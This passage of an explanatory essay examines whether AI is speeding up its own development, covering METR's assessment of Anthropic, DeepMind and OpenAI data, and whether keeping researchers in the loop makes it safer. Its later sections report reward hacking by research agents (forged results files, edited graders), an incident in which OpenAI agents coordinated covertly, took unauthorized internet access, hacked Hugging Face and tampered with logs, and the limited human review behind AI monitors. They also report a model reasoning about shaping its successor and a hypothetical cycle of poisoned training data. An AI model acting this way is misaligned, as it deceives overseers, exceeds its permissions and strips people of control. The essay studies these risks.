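Tadepalli estimates how fast that share shrinks using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still had to do 20% of research, the next doubling would leave them with 8%.

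Some of that growth came from larger training runs, so Tadepalli counts only the 46% that an earlier study attributed to better algorithms. That still gives a return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1. The return for efficiency is just 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while staff numbers at frontier companies have grown about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty. The gains never compounded in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but they did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

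Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and training, so it does not settle the dispute Whitfill and Wu examined.

The result for capability depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI. Recognising that an approach won't work might take an expert only ten minutes but be harder for AI than a week of programming. If much of the remaining human work is like that, AI with a longer time horizon will automate less of it than Tadepalli estimates.

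### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, makes that year's best-known case against runaway gains. He agrees that models have become central to their own development, but says recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, with no loss of efficiency. He expects friction to prevent this, so that progress looks more linear than exponential in hindsight.

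Lambert's first friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error on test data. But a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, a set of methods for automatically choosing a model's design and settings, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

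The second is that extra agents bring diminishing returns. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert uses Amdahl's law to argue that the final bottlenecks will be the intuition of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments.

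The third is that people decide who gets computing power. Lambert does not think this slows progress much, but he doubts that a company would let AI systems spend billions of dollars on research by themselves.

He also refers to the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's term for the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In the growth model, narrow automation keeps θ low, duplicated work lowers λ, and the complexity brake raises β.

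One answer to Lambert is that the growth model already includes diminishing returns. The complexity brake implies that β is above zero, which people who expect an explosion accept. They disagree with him about whether β is larger than λ, and published estimates do not settle this. "Linear" is also ambiguous, because the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about the same amount each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, so a straight line on the index can represent exponential growth in efficiency.

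The frictions may also not last. Amdahl's law sets a fixed ceiling only if people's share of the work is fixed. A model that can plan research and supervise other agents would remove the need for a person to think of 400 tasks a day. Lambert expects models to have the same difficulty thinking of enough tasks before long, and Wen and colleagues' agents converged on a few approaches unless each started with a different direction. But an AI system might learn to assign those directions too.

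Anthropic goes further and argues that the gains compound even if Claude never develops good research taste. If people mostly set directions, which is a small part of the work, and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work than before. This supports a large speed-up, but doesn't by itself show that the gains compound. If setting directions made up 5% of the original work and people kept doing it at the same speed, research could become at most 20 times as fast. To go beyond that, people would have to set directions faster or better, or leave some of them to Claude.

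The argument about computing budgets also depends on results. If AI systems that do research save more computing power than they use, a company has a good reason to give them more of it. AlphaEvolve's saving on Gemini's training was a small example.

Lambert's most important claim is that automation will not produce the big new ideas that open up further progress, such as a way for models to keep learning after training. He expects AI to make the industry extremely good at improving what it already has. Since he wrote, the TasteVal results and one OpenAI researcher's account of Codex's insights have weakened his claim that progress will remain limited by human research intuition. Neither involved an idea that big, but if Anthropic is right that such ideas come years apart, the gains could compound for some time without a new one.

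## Measurements of the whole loop inside AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use their current models to help build the next ones, so the loop already exists in a loose sense. To tell whether the loop speeds up progress, a researcher has to measure how fast a company's models improve, compare that with an earlier period, and work out how much of any change comes from AI. Showing that the gains compound is harder, because the pace has to keep rising as the models get better.

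### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and the company's own analyses of its progress. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

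METR thought beforehand that a large acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and past progress depended heavily on growth in computing power. A faster pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. After seeing the data, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Team members disagreed somewhat, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

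The main public evidence for this judgement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a determines how steeply scores rise. Researchers choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores at once. This puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

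Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's graph shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include models that Anthropic never released. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5. It put the figure at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between the last two figures to the newer models. The estimates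 share most of their data, so they are not separate confirmations of an upward trend.

### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval doesn't account for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

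This sensitivity comes from how an index is built. If a = 1 in the formula above, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%. But a model that is already four units ahead scores 98.2%, and another unit raises this only to 99.3%. The old benchmarks then give almost no information about how much better the new model is, so researchers have to estimate its capability from harder ones. If they overestimate how much harder those are, steady progress will look like acceleration. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

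The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison misleading. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the difference is large, since a factor of 1.4 is a 40% acceleration and a factor of 1.9 is a 90% acceleration.

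Higher scores may not mean equally large gains in real work either. In an earlier note, METR found that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. AECI similarly emphasizes tasks with checkable results. But METR also saw signs that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so AECI could overstate or understate real gains.

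### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute could still have contributed to progress at its usual rate, but that would not explain why progress sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This judgement is subjective and very uncertain, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

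AI helped mostly by assisting researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life". The acceleration at Anthropic has therefore come mainly from people working with AI, as Weston and Foerster would hope. But this is not evidence that their version of collaboration caused the acceleration, because Anthropic also built its models to work with less and less supervision.

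Employees reported much larger effects than METR did. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average estimate in October was that the most capable internal model made them 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 had been half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

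Under Redwood Research's formula relating faster staff to faster progress, Anthropic's overall progress would be about three times as fast if everyone there really worked 12 times as fast. That is near the top of METR's range. METR's central estimate of a twofold acceleration, with 80% of it due to AI, would require staff to work only about 4.2 times as fast. This is compatible with Kwa's July argument that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The formula's exponent is a guess, but the polls and METR's estimate are still hard to reconcile unless employees overestimated their speedup or were thinking of only part of their work.

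METR lists several reasons its estimate might be wrong. It might have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further, or to the automation of more research tasks. It might have overestimated the acceleration if causes other than AI mattered more than it thought, if AECI favours the kinds of task on which models improve fastest, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

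### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but it wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

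Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would add to the risks that worried METR. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace.

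McCandlish's argument is plausible, but it means outsiders can't examine the 80% estimate. The details that a rival could copy might be ways of using AI in research, or training methods that people devised without much help from AI. Readers can partly check METR's reasoning about AECI, but they have to take its view of the cause mostly on trust.

There are some grounds for that trust. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without such a conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees longer-term access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants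 outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that under those terms the company cannot veto findings about risk but can still require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

### A jump, a faster trend or compounding

Suppose a company's index has been rising by 15 points a year and then rises by 29 in a single year. At least three patterns could produce that result, and they lead to very different forecasts. The following numbers are an illustration:

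| Pattern | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| One exceptional model adds 14 points, and the old rate continues | 29 points | 15 points |
| The rate rises once, to 29 points a year | 29 points | 29 points |
| The rate keeps rising steadily, from 15 to 43 points a year by the end of the first year | 29 points | 57 points |

Only the last pattern is compounding. METR's figure of 1.9 compares two average rates, so by itself it is compatible with all three.

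Claude Mythos is the obvious candidate for an exceptional model. It belongs to a larger class than Claude Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the results if only public models are counted. That explanation is much harder to defend once unreleased models are included, because they continued to improve quickly after the jump. METR also considers a lasting change in the trend more plausible with those models included.

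A good part of the measured acceleration could still be a one-off gain, combined with a smaller lasting change. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a reader of METR's report redrew its graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted the data quite well. The reader had expected something like this, so the fit is not an impartial test.

A faster trend could also come from a new training method. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster later that year. Anthropic's models wrote only a few per cent of the company's code at the time, so AI assistance is unlikely to have been the main cause. Progress at a single company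 could likewise speed up for reasons other than AI assistance.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth showed no sign of acceleration. This resembles the pattern the reader found in Anthropic's data. One change in how developers train models can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time, even without better models speeding up research.

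The earlier acceleration also complicates the choice of a baseline. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, just before the whole field sped up. If Anthropic adopted the new methods later than others, its progress in that period would have been unusually slow, and some of its later acceleration would be catching up. This would fit the estimate of 1.4 with all developers included. But catching up should end once a company reaches the frontier, so another year of fast progress would be evidence against this explanation.

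Timing can help separate AI's effect from these causes. A model can improve a successor only if researchers have it early enough to change the successor's design, data or training. The AI available in October 2025 therefore could not have sped up progress in models that were already finished by then. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards is consistent with a delay between researchers getting a model and that model improving later ones.

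The case for compounding depends on what happened within the past year. Estimates of the acceleration rose as Anthropic added newer models, and METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen further. Employees' estimates of their own productivity also doubled in a few months. However, there are few new models, Anthropic has removed the most relevant series from public view, and the polls are weak evidence. The public data favour a faster trend over a jump alone, but they do not yet show that the trend keeps getting steeper.

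METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in the result. Failing to find a bottleneck is also weaker evidence than seeing the pace rise over several model generations.

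### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's research is done by AI. It sorts the work into levels from AL0 (least automated) to AL5 (most automated). According to the index, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

Claude also did most of the rating, which makes it feasible to rate a lot of work. But a model may give too much credit to whoever wrote most of the text in a session, usually another copy of itself. A researcher's most important contribution could be a single sentence, or a conversation that left no record. If the same model rated both months in the same way, the rise would be more trustworthy than the level in either month, though part of the rise could come from researchers keeping fuller records of their work with agents.

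The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company moves. Suppose the 26% corresponded to a quarter of the time that research used to take, and that Claude now did all of it instantly. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

To reach a doubling, AI would also have to save a lot of time on the other 74%. This agrees with METR's finding that Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from assistance. It also means a company could accelerate substantially before AI led much of its research.

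Claude's share can also rise without people doing less, if agents run hundreds of extra experiments. If those experiments have low value, even a large share would add little to the next model.

The rise has nevertheless encouraged forecasts of full automation. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If the rise is from 1% in February to 26% in September, a straight line reaches 50% around April 2027 and 100% in mid-2028. An S-shaped curve, common when a new technology spreads, reaches 50% in November 2026 and 90% the following March.

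Both curves rest on the assumption that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. It is probably harder, since companies hand over the easiest work first. OpenAI's agents, for example, complete a far larger share of some kinds of research task without help than of others. The average can rise quickly while performance on the hardest categories barely improves, and those categories would then determine when full automation arrives.

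### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind looked for a similar acceleration in its own AI progress and reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

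Google DeepMind and Anthropic both had AI write most of their code, but only Anthropic reported a large acceleration. This is important evidence against the view that heavy use of coding agents is enough to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's researchers may have had better agents or used them for more of their experiments, or Google's earlier progress may have been faster, so that it had less catching up to do. The two companies also use different indices, and METR examined only Anthropic.

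AI may have made a difference even though the trend is steady. If improvements were getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without more effort, and AI may have supplied that effort. Google's research would then be faster than it would be without AI, but no faster than two years ago. Many disagreements about acceleration come from confusing these two comparisons.

The same distinction may explain a later remark by the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). By this he meant AI that helps to build its successors. AI could be a major factor in that sense without having changed the overall rate by October. He may also have had newer results in mind, but an interview is much weaker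 evidence than a series of measurements.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's evidence concerns a single stage of development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), it published a record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The usual measure is loss:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next. If a model always gives the right piece a probability of 50%, its loss is 0.69. At 55%, the loss is 0.60. Perplexity is e^loss. It expresses the loss as a number of equally likely choices, which is 2 for the first model and about 1.8 for the second.

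Loss has two advantages over an index of benchmarks. It does not saturate in the same way, because a model can nearly always predict text a little better, and developers do not have to decide how difficult each task is. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025.

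Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. They describe loss roughly as

loss = E + k × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, E is the part of the text that no model could predict, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power removes 11% of the loss that remains above E. Every further tenfold increase therefore brings a smaller reduction than the one before.

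More computing power alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. If OpenAI's training compute had grown fivefold a year until 2025, it would then have had to grow at least 5⁷-fold a year, or about 78,000-fold, for loss to fall seven times as fast through compute alone. Changes in algorithms or data must have contributed most of the gain.

This does not mean that OpenAI's research has become seven times as fast. A single good idea can lower loss sharply in one generation, so it is hard to tell a jump from a lasting trend in this record, as it is in Anthropic's index. Loss on one company's code can also fall because developers train on more text that resembles it. Loss is also only loosely related to useful abilities, many of which come from later stages of training.

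The record also does not show what caused the improvement. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but AI could have sped up those advances by running experiments and fixing code. OpenAI said a flood of pretraining advances made by AI could conceivably begin in 2027. The data are therefore good evidence that pretraining progressed unusually fast, but little evidence so far that AI's ideas drove that progress.

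### Signs visible from outside

People without access to a company's data can look for acceleration in what AI produces. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to examine whether language models had sped up discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records avoid the weaknesses of self-reports, and they contain real results, such as proofs and software flaws, rather than benchmark scores. But they mostly measure what AI can do for other fields. One better model can produce many new proofs even if it took as long to build as earlier models. Discoveries in algorithms are more relevant to the loop, provided that developers can use them in training.

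Revenue is another public measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold.

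For example, if one company grows from 10 to 35 to 122 over two years and another from 1 to 10 to 100, neither company's growth rate rises in the second year, but their combined growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold. An index of the best models could show a similar effect when a fast-improving developer overtakes a slower one.

Anthropic's sales growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). METR found that Anthropic's models improved faster than ever in roughly the same months. Sales depend on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so faster or slower sales growth is a poor guide to the speed of research.

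### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the danger that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

Since then, the dispute has been over whether AI has doubled the speed of research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

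METR also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of the acceleration just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

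METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. Based on her own reading of Anthropic's report and policy, she thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

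Whether she is right depends partly on what has to double. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, for all reasons together. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. On that reckoning, total progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast before AI's contribution reached a doubling:

1 + 0.8 × (2.25 − 1) = 2

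METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a factor for AI between 1.24 and 2.6, so the data are consistent with either answer. Anthropic would be almost exactly at the threshold if the test counted progress from all causes, and slightly below it if the test counted only AI's contribution.

The comparison period also matters. METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI, whereas the August report compared the present with a world without AI. If ideas have become harder to find since 2024, research without AI would be slower now than in 2024. AI's true effect would then be larger than 1.8, and could well be above two even if the company's total acceleration were not.

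A sharp threshold is hard to apply to a quantity that METR, with eleven weeks of access, could only place between 1.3 and 3. Better tests might narrow the range, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A company that waits for firm proof that it has crossed such a threshold may not get it until one or two models later. McCandlish said Anthropic's report would set out where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

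## Does keeping researchers in the loop make it safer?

Weston and Foerster's safety argument is comparative. They hold that AI research with people in it is safer than AI improving itself alone, and that conclusion needs several premises:

1. Researchers who take part in each step can tell when the AI has made a mistake or cheated.
2. When they notice a problem, they have the time and authority to change course.
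3. With the AI's help, they can solve safety problems quickly enough to keep up with its growing abilities.
4. The AI does not shape its successor in ways they miss.
5. Companies keep researchers involved even when this slows the work.

Weston and Foerster say little about whether an AI might corrupt its successor or whether companies would accept a slower pace, though their argument depends on the answers to both questions. The argument also leaves out the option of not building superintelligence. Someone who prefers not to build it could accept every premise and still object to co-improvement.

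### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more precise relative of this idea years earlier. In iterated amplification, a person with help from AI supervises the training of the next AI. Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018):

1. Start with a person and a weak model.
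2. Give the person a question that is too hard to answer alone. The person breaks it into smaller questions, puts these to copies of the model and combines the answers.
3. Train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
4. Replace the old model with the new one and go back to step 2 with harder questions.

Suppose a person wants to know whether a long training program contains a hidden fault. The person asks copies of the model what each part should do and whether it does that, then looks into any conflicting answers. The next model learns to give the verdict in one step. With copies of that model, the person can examine a whole research project.

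Christiano hoped that the supervisor, a person working with many copies of the current model, would always be more capable than the single model being trained. This works only if people can split hard questions into parts they can judge, and if errors stay small from round to round. If each round preserved 99% of what the person intended, 20 rounds would preserve only 82%. The 2018 experiments used simple problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a short program in place of the person. They therefore provide little evidence about whether people could supervise AI research this way.

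Co-improvement is a looser arrangement in which researchers do some of the work and should become more capable. But Weston and Foerster give no procedure for keeping them ahead of the system they supervise.

In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) now puts the chance of AI taking control from people at roughly 50% if developers build it as quickly and easily as they can, though he calls this a subjective judgement. One of his reasons is that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly. A researcher may then be working with a model that is good at making bad work look sound.

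### Can researchers notice cheating?

Li and colleagues built a benchmark called HackBench to test whether AI monitors can find reward hacking in the full record of a research agent's work. It contains 169 records from 13 machine-learning tasks, and every record includes at least one hack. In one type of hack, the agent writes a false results file with a perfect score. In another, it edits the grading program to use the best score from several runs instead of the average. An agent asked to make a language model run faster returned meaningless text during the speed test, which raised the measured speed by nearly half.

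Natural hacks were too rare and too similar for a broad test, so only 41 of the records contain them. For the other 128, Li and colleagues had a model insert hacking commands into a real record and alter the later output to match. The median record has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. The median record is also more than a million characters long and would take about 12 hours to read as ordinary prose at 250 words a minute.

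The monitor has to name the exact commands that make up the hack. Precision is the share of the commands it names that really are hacks, and recall is the share of the hacks that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues calculated all three for each record and then averaged them:

| Monitor | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.88 | 72.64 | 69.68 |
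| Muse Wonder | 61.47 | 64.98 | 67.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.99 | 68.55 | 54.84 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.66 | 54.10 | 56.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52.47 | 54.59 | 58.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.90 | 57.87 | 55.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.03 | 38.39 | 44.71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.33 | 32.96 | 37.40 |

These scores are less discouraging when a researcher checks what the monitor flags than when the monitor works alone. If a record contains one hack and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, F1 is only 67, but the researcher has two commands to check instead of 264. Missed hacks are more serious than false alarms because nothing prompts the researcher to look for them. On average, Claude Opus 5 missed 27% of the hacking commands in each record.

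HackBench has no records of honest work, so it cannot measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag such work. It may also overstate how well monitors perform, since Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for natural hacks, and any that it overlooked are missing from the test. On the other hand, developers have since released stronger models. Agents in the preliminary experiments also rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly forbade it, so researchers can reduce the problem with little effort.

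The benchmark tested only models, and a human expert may notice things that a monitor does not. In a case Li and colleagues mention, METR had agents compete to train a small language model quickly. Some agents froze the model's weights or stopped training the moment they reached the target. METR needed the contest's human maintainer to distinguish such brittle gains from real improvements.

That maintainer knew the task well and was looking for tricks. In July 2026, OpenAI staff missed something much larger. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) recounts that agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They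 also tried to tamper with records of their actions. According to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*, OpenAI learned of this only after one of the companies under attack started tracing it.

### Steering when AI does most of the work

People can steer a project without reading everything, as managers do, if reliable information reaches them in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examines how far this still holds. It distinguishes between handing AI the work, the review of the work and the decisions. Agents already do most of the work, and other AI systems do most of the review. People still set the broad directions and make decisions such as whether to release a model.

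On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, which is one or two in every thousand. People review about 50 of the flagged records. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that at most one record in a million (0.0001%) reaches a human reviewer. Their figure for coding agents at OpenAI is between 0.001% and 0.01%.

These figures count only dedicated safety review, not researchers reading their own agents' output, so people may still look at some of the rest. Reviewing a low share could be reasonable if the monitors reliably picked out the worst cases. But Anthropic has not extensively tested the later steps, in which AI summarises the flagged records and people review the selection. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well human reviewers catch what monitors miss.

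Agents also keep working while people review their behaviour. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. This partly supports Weston and Foerster, because a person was there and the run did stop, but an agent can do a lot in almost three hours. A large incident would be harder to handle. If it produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the review would take 100 weeks, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

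Making the final decision does not guarantee control either. If AI runs the experiments, summarises the results and proposes the next step, a researcher may be choosing between options the AI framed. Pistillo and colleagues cite AI companies' own reports that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Chan and colleagues warn that if people take less part in AI R&D, they could lose the opportunity and expertise to find and fix problems.

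### How a model can shape its successor

An AI partner that writes code, filters training data and grades answers can influence the next model in many ways, and it can do damage unintentionally. The scores that research agents receive can also serve as training rewards, so if an agent cheats to raise its score and nobody notices, the next model learns that cheating works.

A model might also try to influence its successor deliberately. Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned during training, without prompting, about how its actions there would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. The finding does not show that a model has sabotaged its successor.

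Pistillo and colleagues describe how deliberate interference could build up over time. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could slip flaws into the next model's training data or weaken the tests that would reveal them. That model would then help build a third, more capable model with the same goals. This "misalignment cycle" is hypothetical, but developers might not recognise a misaligned model before they relied on it. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

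Researchers in the loop could interrupt such a cycle by checking training data and tests independently. They couldn't rely too much on the model they were checking, or on closely related models, which may miss the same errors.

### Will companies accept the delay?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that AI development will follow Weston and Foerster's plan. In issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, he calls co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve, and quotes a line from the television series *The Wire*, "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". He suggests that the researchers may be expressing anxiety about a world they see coming, in which AI R&D is automated. He does not argue that automating it would be better.

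Companies have a strong incentive to prove him right. Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for human input, according to an Anthropic figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite. An idle agent leaves computing power free for others, but the wait still delays each project. Elon Musk said publicly in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at his company xAI. He expected model improvement to be fully automated by the end of 2027 at the latest, the Los Angeles Times reports.

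The best reply to Clark is that companies respond to conditions that people can change. While researchers still improve the results, a company that removes them also harms itself. METR found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came mostly from AI assisting people. The commercial reason to keep researchers involved will weaken as models improve. After that, a company that keeps them for safety will lose ground to rivals that do not, unless the same rules bind them all.

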